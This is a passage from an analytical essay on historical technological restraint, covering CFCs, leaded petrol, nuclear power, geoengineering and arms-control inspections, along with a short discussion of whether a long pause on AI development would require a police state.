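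Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months. Assuming deaths were spread evenly over the pandemic, that would have saved 90,000 to 110,000 lives in the United States. Comparing the years before and after vaccination gives only 20,000, and he thinks both figures are too low. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes a study that estimated the time saved at between one and eight months.

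The two-month figure looks optimistic because it assumes researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020. But Heninger also says these preparations take at least eight months, so researchers would have had to start in November 2019, before anyone had identified the virus. If they had started in January 2020, the trial would have ended in November, about when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Pfizer's trial was quick partly because covid was so common, as an opponent of challenge trials had argued that June in Genetic Literacy Project's *Human challenge trials* (2020). Heninger's faster alternative, which would have skipped the preparations and exposed volunteers directly to sick people, might have produced results by May, but he calls it very speculative.

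### How strong was the temptation?

Korzekwa's biggest doubt about all three cases is that no single actor could have captured most of the value. Heninger estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, 1 per cent or less of the benefit to the world. A coastal city could build sea walls for the same money or less. The biggest oil companies could perhaps afford to cool the planet, but they would risk losing important markets in a backlash.

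The same problem affects the other two technologies. A power company that replaces coal with nuclear power can't charge people downwind for cleaner air. Heninger thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by selling a vaccine two months earlier, but Korzekwa is unsure, because demand wasn't changing that quickly.

This makes the cases weaker evidence against the industry view. Olson's argument about diffuse interests applies to benefits as well as harms. When a technology's benefits are widely spread, few people will fight for it, so even a fairly weak norm may be enough to stop it.

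Germany's nuclear phase-out is a better test because the reactors' owners had a lot to lose. They sued, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. The money reduced their losses, and some of the owners also ran coal plants, but public opposition still closed a business they wanted to keep.

In the United States, AI has recently given nuclear power the kind of concentrated support that it used to lack. AI companies need huge amounts of electricity and are few and rich, unlike the general public. In May 2025 the White House ordered a reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticises the reform as weakening safety for the sake of AI. The institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* points out that reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, too long to keep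 up safely with AI. AI isn't the only reason for the change in policy, since Congress had already subsidised new reactors in 2022.

### Did the protesters make the difference?

When a technology is abandoned after a protest, the protest may not be the reason. In early 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, and Swedish environmental groups wrote to Harvard researchers asking them to cancel a balloon flight meant to prepare for a geoengineering experiment. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, so the letter very probably influenced the decision. The effect of protest is less clear for a British balloon test that organisers called off in 2012. Campaigners had opposed it, but the project also had a conflict of interest over a patent application, which its lead scientist gave as a reason for stopping. Korzekwa admits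 that he doesn't fully understand how such small groups have blocked these experiments.

In Germany, the accident at Fukushima, the protests that followed and the strength of the Green Party all added to the pressure to phase out nuclear power. France kept its reactors after the same accident, so the accident alone wasn't enough. Germany's anti-nuclear movement had begun decades earlier with a local campaign at Wyhl, and the Greens had won a phase-out as part of an earlier coalition, though Angela Merkel's government reversed it. Those years of organising may have mattered more than the marches of 2011.

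The effect of a protest is the difference between the chance of the outcome with it and the chance without it. Suppose Germany had a 40 per cent chance of abandoning nuclear power without protests and a 60 per cent chance with them. The protests then added 20 percentage points. Treating the second figure as 100 per cent because the phase-out happened would overstate their effect as 60 points. Nobody can observe either chance directly, so any estimate is partly guesswork.

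### Would a lasting halt to AI need a police state?

Some critics of a long halt to AI think it would require something close to tyranny. Nora Belrose fears that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban could become a permanent dictatorship. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) thinks an indefinite pause would probably need a "worldwide police state". They worry that research would move to countries with looser rules, and that better methods would eventually let people build dangerous systems on a personal computer.

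In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger replies by imagining someone who was told in 1978 that no American company would start and finish another nuclear reactor for decades. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or a world government. Instead, the rules gradually became stricter, the industry stagnated, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

Heninger argues that preventing invention is easier than preventing copying. Most innovation in a field happens in a few cities, which need capital, skilled people and the prospect of profit. When a government suppresses this innovation, it usually doesn't move abroad. Countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Russia and China relaxed their rules and approved covid vaccines before the West did, but their vaccines were less effective. He expects AI to be similar because training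 needs expensive hardware that governments can track, and because algorithms would improve more slowly once money and talent had gone elsewhere.

Heninger's evidence mostly concerns pauses of about 50 years. Matthew Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold back AI for that long but doubts it could do so for 1,000 years. Heninger answers that a police state would face the same difficulty, since any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it.

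Readers objected on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*. One pointed out that Heninger left out failed bans, which tend to involve things that people can make cheaply and in secret. Another argued that an AI system can pay for itself within a few years, much sooner than a reactor, so politicians will find it harder to refuse. A commenter also warned that cheap drones may soon let governments enforce far stricter bans than any in the past, which would make history a poor guide to how oppressive a ban could become. Even a peaceful 50-year ban could do great harm if advanced AI would have cured diseases, because many people alive today would die before it ended.

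One reply to the second objection was that most policymakers expected AI to add perhaps one percentage point to economic growth, and that governments had passed up gains like that before. This was plausible in 2023 but is less so now that the White House has tried to override state AI laws in the name of competitiveness.

Korzekwa raises a harder problem for Heninger's comparison. Two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, so a country can avoid most of the danger by preventing most of the plants. The world could tolerate France building reactors while Italy closed its own, and it survived the Soviet Union's secret work on biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, a ban on AI would have to be more effective than these restraints were.

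## Must industry gain before a harmful product is withdrawn? CFCs and leaded petrol

Solar geoengineering and vaccine challenge trials had few rich defenders, which made them easier to stop. CFCs and leaded petrol were already earning money every year for large companies, including the American chemical firm DuPont, which sold both CFCs and the lead additive. They are a harder test of the claim that public pressure can end a profitable business. They also test the industry view that makers will hold out until stopping costs them nothing.

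### CFCs from the first warning to the ban

CFCs contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies first sold them in 1928 as a refrigerator coolant, to replace gases that were poisonous or flammable. They were later used in spray cans, insulating foam and the fluids that clean circuit boards. CFCs hardly react with anything, which made them safe to handle but also means they last for decades in the air. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

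In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer and cataracts.

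According to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997), DuPont, which made more than half of America's CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, responded by asking for a delay of two or three years while industry-funded scientists tested the theory. The company warned that more than 200,000 American jobs were at stake, and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. In 1975 it defended CFCs in full-page newspaper advertisements (Multinational Monitor, 1990).

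Shoppers and consumer brands began turning away from CFC sprays before the US government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would take CFCs out of its sprays, and other brands followed. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, as did a few other countries, including Canada. The brands could switch cheaply to pump sprays or other propellants, but DuPont had no replacement of its own ready to sell. Smith (1998), in an analysis of DuPont's ethics, estimates that the company lost a third of its CFC business.

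In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed limiting other uses of CFCs, and the producers and their customers formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist. The pressure then eased as new studies cut the predicted loss of ozone from about 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, took office. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes.

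But the EPA had also formally found that CFCs were dangerous, and under American law that obliged it to act. When it didn't, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview with its lawyer David Doniger, says that the settlement required a decision on CFC production by 1986. American firms therefore faced the prospect of limits at home that their European competitors would escape. (Doniger is describing his own side's work and may give the lawsuit too much credit.)

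In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists disagreed about whether CFCs were the cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists modelled the effects of growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss under almost every scenario. That September the company announced its support for international limits.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998, restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and threatened to ban trade in products made with CFCs. Strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole came only after the signing. Early in 1988 DuPont told US senators that severe cuts would be unwarranted and irresponsible. In March a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern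 hemisphere, and within about a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs. In 1990 governments agreed in London to end production by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries, and in 1992 they tightened the rules again.

### DuPont's reasons for changing sides

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont backed the treaty largely because it expected to profit. The loss of the aerosol market had left American factories with spare capacity, and CFC prices hadn't risen in real terms for more than a decade. The company expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors had the skill to make them. But no customer would pay that price while CFCs were available, so only governments could create the market, by limiting CFCs.

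Suppose a company makes CFCs for $950 a tonne and sells 100 tonnes at $1,000 each, for a profit of $5,000. After a ban, it sells 40 tonnes of a substitute that costs $4,000 a tonne to make and sells for $5,000. Its profit rises to $40,000, eight times as much. These figures are invented, except for the fivefold increase in price. Customers might not resist the higher price very hard, because the coolant is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

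A treaty also suited DuPont better than an American law because it would bind European producers too. European firms suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, and accepted limits only reluctantly.

Others have pointed to expired patents. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, quotes Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN's environment programme during the negotiations. He said that the industry supported the treaty because CFCs were no longer under patent and the treaty gave companies a chance to sell more profitable compounds. His second reason agrees with Maxwell and Briscoe. But according to Smith, the patents expired in the 1940s, which is too early to explain why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

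DuPont's research budget is more of a problem for the profit explanation. If the company had planned since 1986 to take over a new market, it should have been spending heavily on substitutes. Smith found that its research spending on them, as a share of sales, stayed below half the company's average until 1988 and reached the average only after the treaty. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) puts the spending at more than $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989. DuPont did have earlier work to build on. Dialogue Earth reports that it identified HFC-134a, later the leading substitute, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980.

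In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives more credit to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who persuaded both the US government and DuPont. A DuPont manager told Congress that nobody mentioned money in the week of the 1988 decision. Maxwell and Briscoe give this testimony little weight because they think the company had already made the important choice in 1986. The two accounts are also hard to separate, because each new finding about ozone gave DuPont's scientists more reason to worry and its managers more reason to expect regulation.

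DuPont didn't get all the gains it may have expected from the withdrawal of CFCs. Electronics firms switched to cleaning with water or found ways to avoid cleaning altogether, which destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress also taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and limited some of the substitutes.

### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

Eugenie Dugoua tested the common claim that the Montreal Protocol succeeded because substitutes already existed in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025). If the claim is right, the treaty mostly required firms to do what they were about to do anyway.

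Dugoua searched 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for the names of 14 chemicals that experts at the time considered good candidates to replace CFCs. Mentions were rare until 1987 and then rose steeply. That could have happened without the treaty, for example if all chemical research was booming. She therefore needed to compare the substitutes with chemicals that such a boom would also have affected but the treaty would not. She used hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde, which industry uses in similar ways but which have nothing to do with ozone. She picked the 28 whose trends before 1987 were closest to those of the substitutes.

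The effect of the treaty is then the change in the substitutes minus the change in the control chemicals:

effect = (S after − S before) − (C after − C before)

Here S is the average number of patents a year that mention a substitute, and C is the same for a control chemical. If S rose from 5 to 28 while C rose from 5 to 7, the effect would be 23 − 2 = 21 patents a year.

Her actual estimate is also about 21 extra patents a year for each substitute between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400 per cent on the pre-treaty average of 5.4. Articles rose by 576 per cent, from a lower base. These figures come from the manuscript of June 2023, which the journal accepted three days later.

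This method counts a patent more than once if it mentions several substitutes, as many do. Dugoua's second method counts each patent once and compares the total with a mix of control chemicals weighted to match the substitutes before the treaty. It gives 84 extra patents a year, an increase of about 135 per cent, and 49 extra articles, an increase of about 177 per cent. These figures are lower than the first method's and probably safer, but they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

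Monthly counts of patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually over several years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. If firms had already done the research in secret, they should have rushed to file as soon as the treaty was signed, before a competitor did. DuPont and its rival Allied did file a few patents within weeks that later proved influential, so they probably had a head start on some technologies. Of the 566 firms that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87 per cent had never done so before, although the experienced minority filed more than half of the patents.

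Dugoua also checked whether worried consumers drove the research. Six of the substitutes were used only in products that shoppers never see, such as industrial chillers, and patents for almost all six substitutes rose sharply too.

Dugoua's comparison can't isolate the effect of the treaty, because the evidence about the ozone hole, DuPont's 1988 announcement, the later amendments and new national laws affected all 14 substitutes at about the same time. Dugoua says her estimate includes the effects of the amendments and laws. A firm that read the 1988 panel's findings might have expected a ban even without the Montreal treaty. The study is therefore good evidence that most of the work on substitutes came after governments began to act, but weaker evidence of how much of it the 1987 treaty caused.

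### How both readings can be right

Maxwell and Briscoe write that producers had identified promising alternatives by the early 1980s. Dugoua agrees that chemists had known the molecules for decades. But firms still had to test whether the molecules were toxic, learn to make them cheaply in bulk, and adapt equipment designed for CFCs. A company can back a treaty because it expects to develop substitutes successfully, then do most of that development once the treaty has guaranteed it a market. Firms patent more when they expect more profit, so Dugoua's results are roughly what we should expect if Maxwell and Briscoe are right.

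The profit motive explains why the largest producer stopped blocking an agreement, and why it wanted one that covered its foreign rivals. Dugoua's account, in which each cut makes the next one cheaper, explains how governments could agree to a complete ban in 1990 when they had managed only a 50 per cent cut three years earlier.

Suppose each half of a country's CFC use does $4 billion of harm. In 1987, replacing the first half would cost $1 billion and replacing the second half $6 billion, so the government agrees to give up only the first. Firms then develop substitutes to meet that target, and the cost of replacing the second half falls to $3 billion. The government now agrees to a full ban, which it would have refused at the start.

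Falkner adds that firms greatly influenced how quickly this happened. World use of CFC-113, the main solvent in electronics, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, although experts had expected it to be one of the hardest to replace. Refrigerator makers had close ties with the chemical companies and waited for them to supply a new coolant. Greenpeace showed that they had another option when, in 1992, it persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German company to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons. By 1996 such refrigerators had 90 per cent of the German household market. The German chemical producer Hoechst had hoped to sell its own substitute to the same customers.

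The bans on CFC aerosols in the 1970s are the best evidence that a harmful product can be withdrawn without its producers gaining. DuPont fought the bans, lost a large part of its market and had nothing to sell instead. But the companies that sold the sprays had cheap alternatives to CFCs, so the bans didn't require every powerful company to accept a loss.

### Illegal production of CFC-11

The treaty later had to deal with cheating. Production of CFC-11, used to make insulating foam, was supposed to end worldwide in 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter, to some 59,000 tonnes a year between 2014 and 2016. NOAA (2021), the American agency that runs one of the two monitoring networks, attributes at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei.

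Air samples could show which region the emissions came from, but not which companies were responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces confirmed that they used CFC-11. Traders said it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked better. EIA reported that China increased its inspections and that the plastics industry's own association called for a boycott of illegal chemicals. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019.

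DuPont's profits from substitutes gave a small foam maker in Shandong no reason to use them. The ban was purely a cost to that firm, which complied only when inspectors came. Scientists could detect violations of the ban because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and has hardly any natural source, which isn't true of most harmful products.

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstock (raw material for other chemicals), because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, found that much more escapes. IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* gives their projected leakage rate as 3.6 per cent for the rest of the century, enough to delay the ozone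 layer's recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years. The layer is still recovering. The 2025 Antarctic hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), though the weather also affects its size from year to year.

### Leaded petrol and the demand for proof

In 1921 Thomas Midgley found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engine knock, the uneven burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. Alcohol also worked, but only in much larger amounts, and General Motors couldn't control its supply through a patent. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey founded the Ethyl Corporation in 1924 to sell the lead additive.

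That October, five workers at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey went mad and died. New York City and several other places banned the fuel, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that exhaust would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be in use almost everywhere before anyone noticed the harm. According to Multinational Monitor, General Motors' director of research had assured the president of the American Medical Association that even long exposure to the exhaust was not dangerous.

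A government committee then spent about seven months examining some 250 drivers and garage workers. It reported in 1926 that it had no good grounds for a ban, but that the period was too short to rule out slow poisoning. It asked for further research at public expense, but the government left that research to the industry for the next four decades.

Most of the research took place at the Kettering Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati, with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. The laboratory's director, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical adviser. He told the 1925 conference that the industry would stop selling the additive if anyone could show that it endangered the public. DuPont made much the same promise about CFCs fifty years later. Such promises put the burden of proof on people who lack the money to meet it, and sales continue in the meantime.

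Kehoe's evidence had a basic flaw. He found lead in everyone he tested, including Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic, and concluded that some lead in the body was natural and harmless. But the villagers ate from lead-glazed pottery, so they had been exposed too. He also argued that nobody was poisoned below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 millilitres of blood. US health officials now treat 3.5 micrograms in the same volume of a child's blood as a reason to follow up.

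The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology. In the 1950s he had used lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth. Lead from the air kept contaminating his samples, so he built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories, where he could also measure natural lead levels. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as their distant ancestors. He and his colleagues later found that recent snow in Greenland contained roughly 200 times as much lead as the oldest ice they tested. Kehoe had shown that his subjects' lead levels were typical, but Patterson argued that typical levels were far from natural. He soon lost research funding from the American Petroleum Institute and the US Public Health Service.

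### How the United States removed the lead

Unleaded petrol came to filling stations to protect catalytic converters, not because of Patterson's findings. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several pollutants other than lead by about 90 per cent, and they chose to do it with catalytic converters, exhaust devices that turn harmful gases into less harmful ones. Lead coats the metal in a converter and ruins it, so the EPA ordered large filling stations to offer unleaded petrol from July 1974. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962 and now needed unleaded fuel.

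Older cars could still use leaded petrol, and the EPA decided to limit its use too, on health grounds. Ethyl sued. A panel of judges struck the rules down, but in 1976 the full appeals court restored them and held that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm.

The early limits applied to the average lead content of all the petrol a refiner sold. As drivers bought more unleaded petrol, refiners could put more lead into each leaded gallon and still comply. In 1982 the EPA closed this loophole with a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol. It lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986.

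The agency's economists estimated what the last step would cost and save in 1986:

| Effect in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure and heart disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Lower car maintenance costs | 914 |
| Children's medical care and special teaching | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost to refiners | −608 |

The research on blood pressure was new, and the EPA didn't rely on it. Without it, the benefits were still about $1.9 billion, three times the cost. A refiner that cut its lead early could also sell its unused allowance to another refiner. That reduced the cost to the industry, but refiners as a group still paid for a rule whose benefits went to other people.

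National surveys had given the agency unusually clear evidence. Between 1976 and 1980 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 37 per cent, closely following the fall in the amount of lead that refiners used. The average over that whole survey was 12.8 micrograms per 100 millilitres, and by the 1988 to 1991 survey it had dropped to 2.8. Food companies had also stopped sealing most cans with lead solder, so petrol doesn't account for the whole decline. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

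Elsewhere the additive's makers kept selling it, and Innospec used bribes to do so. As late as 2002, most poorer countries still used leaded petrol. Many had old refineries that needed expensive new equipment to make unleaded petrol, and few had a regulator that could force the change. Sales of leaded petrol for cars ended worldwide in 2021, when Algeria used up its last stocks, although many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

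### Five differences between the cases

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Cheap for sprays, but years of work for cooling | Known from the start, but more expensive for refiners |
| Producers | Fewer than half a dozen major ones | A handful |
| Who held the knowledge | Mostly university and government scientists | An industry-funded laboratory until the 1960s |
| Regulators' capacity | The EPA existed before the first warning | Very little in the 1920s, strong in the US from the 1970s, weak in many countries into the 2000s |
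| Industries that gained | Large chemical companies | Carmakers and converter makers, but only after 1970 |

How long an industry resists seems to depend more on whether its companies can sell the replacement than on how many companies there are. DuPont could hope to supply the next coolant, while Ethyl had much less to offer a refiner who no longer wanted lead. Both industries were small enough to organise easily, as Olson would expect, yet CFC producers gave way after little more than a decade and lead producers held on for most of a century.

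With five differences and only two cases, nobody can say which difference mattered most. Comparing periods within one country helps a little. In the United States, substitutes for lead had existed since the 1920s, so their existence can't explain why restraint began when it did. The number of companies selling the additive had grown from one to four by 1970, but four is still few enough to organise easily. Three other things changed between 1965 and 1975, too close together for their effects to be separated: Patterson ended the industry's dominance of the science, Congress gave the newly created EPA real powers over fuel and cars, and carmakers came to need unleaded fuel.

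The 1985 rule is easier to interpret because carmakers already had most of what they wanted: by then, anyone with a newer car could buy unleaded petrol. Carmakers still gained something, since some drivers ruined their converters by filling up with cheaper leaded fuel. But the EPA cut the lead in the remaining leaded petrol by more than 90 per cent anyway. It could do this because it had its own economists, blood surveys and a court ruling that let it act on risk, whereas in the 1920s the Public Health Service had to ask Ethyl's owners to cooperate. The regulator's strength is easy to overlook in the CFC case, where the EPA's legal duty to act helped push DuPont toward a treaty.

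### What would separate the two views

The order of events can help to distinguish the industry view from the view that regulation comes first, since both predict that producers will eventually support a ban and invest in substitutes. If the industry view is right, companies should find a profitable way to leave the old product before governments set binding limits. If regulation comes first, companies that still oppose the limits should start investing once they believe the limits are unavoidable.

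DuPont's internal papers from 1986 could help establish its motive. A forecast of profits from substitutes would support the industry view if it assumed no new American rules. If it assumed that the EPA was about to act, it would support the other view, because DuPont would only have been making the best of a loss it expected anyway. Dugoua points out that share prices can't settle the matter for DuPont, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

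Court rulings might provide a better test, since companies can't easily predict them. If refiners put off buying equipment to replace lead when judges struck down the EPA's rules, and resumed when the full court restored them in 1976, the rules were driving the investment. If refiners kept buying at the same pace, demand for unleaded petrol from owners of new cars was probably enough to drive it.

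Comparisons between countries could test the industry view more directly. If it is right, countries with no producer of the lead additive should have banned it sooner than similarly wealthy countries that had one. Algeria, the last country to stop using the additive, had to import it, which counts against the industry view if "industry" means only the additive's makers. But the Algerian government was regulating its own refineries, and would have had to pay to modernise them.

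## Will states give up technologies that bring military advantage?

Weapons are a harder test of restraint than CFCs or leaded petrol, because a state that gives up a weapon may lose a war to a rival that secretly kept it. States still sometimes agree to limit weapons, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have tried to explain which weapons they limit.

### Inspections that reveal too much

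Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, when doing so could often keep the same balance of power for less money. They note that the world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. If it refuses, inspection must have some other drawback.

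Inspectors learn more than whether a state is cheating. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. For an arms control deal to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, the two sides go on arming.

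In the racing game, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 5 if it races alone. Suppose they agree to hold back and one considers cheating. If it is caught, the other side races too and the cheat gets 1; otherwise the cheat gets 5. If d is the chance of being caught, cheating is worth 5 − 4d on average. Complying is worth 3, so cheating is worth more unless d is at least one half.

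Suppose that inspections good enough to detect cheating half the time also expose secrets, at a loss of c to each side. Complying is then worth 3 − c, so both sides do better by racing if c is more than 2. A side that cheats but admits inspectors also loses c, so the required chance of detection doesn't change. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Weapon | Chance of catching a cheat without inspectors | Cost of the inspections needed | Value of a deal to each side | Result |
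|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warship | 0.8 | None needed | 3 | Deal without inspectors |
| Mobile missile | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | Deal with inspectors |
| Military aircraft | 0.2 | 3 | 0 | Race, worth 1 to each |

The more a state could gain by cheating undetected, the better detection must be. If an undetected cheat got 9 instead of 5, d would have to be at least three-quarters. But in Coe and Vaynman's model, even a huge gain doesn't rule out a deal. If inspectors could see every violation and nothing else, they would catch any cheat at once, and cheating would be no better than racing openly. In their theory, deals fail only because inspectors would also see other secrets.

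### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods, starting with the dispute over Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended these programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and American officials concluded that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed the inspectors to protect himself. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to see the palaces where he lived, which were large enough to hide weapons work. The office that had concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites linked to his residences or security, and in recordings of Saddam's meetings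 his officials discuss the danger to him.

This is good evidence of Saddam's motives, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's further claim that there would have been no war without the trade-off. Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 and even let them into some palaces, but the United States invaded within four months. The American government may have wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

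The second test covers the years between the world wars. In treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the main naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were almost certain to notice it. The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon switch to bombers, so a treaty limiting air forces would have needed inspectors inside factories.

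Britain opposed such inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to help defend France against Germany, and the French would have trusted that promise less if they had seen how little Britain had. The Allies had imposed intrusive inspections on Germany after its defeat, and both Britain and France thought they had worked, so the obstacle wasn't technical.

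The third test compares negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement in 1972. By then each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite. But satellites could not track the smaller missiles on mobile launchers under discussion in the 1980s. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms.

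In a second round, from 1985 to 1987, the negotiators settled for inspections at a single production plant. A sensor there could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. The resulting INF Treaty eliminated all land-based intermediate-range missiles.

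The INF talks are the most persuasive case, because the countries and the weapons stayed the same while the inspection plan changed. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted an agreement. A leader who wants a deal will probably find inspectors less frightening, so the decision to negotiate may partly explain the new view of the risk from inspections.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three tests account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in important cases, but it did not necessarily cause that share of the spending.

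### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests, but the talks broke down over a small difference in the number of inspections. Instruments could detect explosions in the air from far away, but an underground test can look like a small earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three visits a year in 1960, when the United States was suggesting 20. It withdrew the offer in 1961, saying the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, and the Soviet Union said it might accept two or three.

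The American figure of 20 came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. That implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose ten of them were secret tests and the inspectors chose sites at random. Three visits would have a 27 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 53 per cent chance. In the simple game only seven visits would be enough to deter a cheat. (Real inspectors would have done better than this by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a state that wanted only one secret test would have been much harder to catch.)

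The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, gave a reason for resisting inspections that fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The U.S. State Department's *338. Editorial Note* records that Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators on 15 July 1963 that he would accept no inspections. Three weeks later the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which they could monitor from a distance, but left underground testing legal.

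Along with secrecy, opposition within the United States was an obstacle. Burr and Montford write that President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections, not far above the Soviet offer. But his military chiefs wanted to keep testing so that the United States could stay ahead in nuclear weapons, and conservative senators insisted on an ironclad system.

People who oppose a treaty for other reasons can always demand more inspections than the other side will accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that they succeed in blocking treaties only because the inspections that would satisfy them are usually too dangerous to allow. That may be true of people who sincerely worried about cheating, but the military chiefs wanted to carry out the tests.

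### Why some weapons are easier to limit

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Their paper, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), covers 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms since about 1760. They divided some of these into periods to account for changes in the technology, giving 29 cases in total.

They rated each case as high or low on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how differently the military and civilian versions are developed and deployed, and how quickly someone could convert one to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends on its range of uses and its cost. Inspectors have to look more closely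 when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and a closer look reveals more secrets when the technology is widely used.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range rockets after 1970. Both led to agreements | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Many agreements, with no inspections or tightly limited ones |
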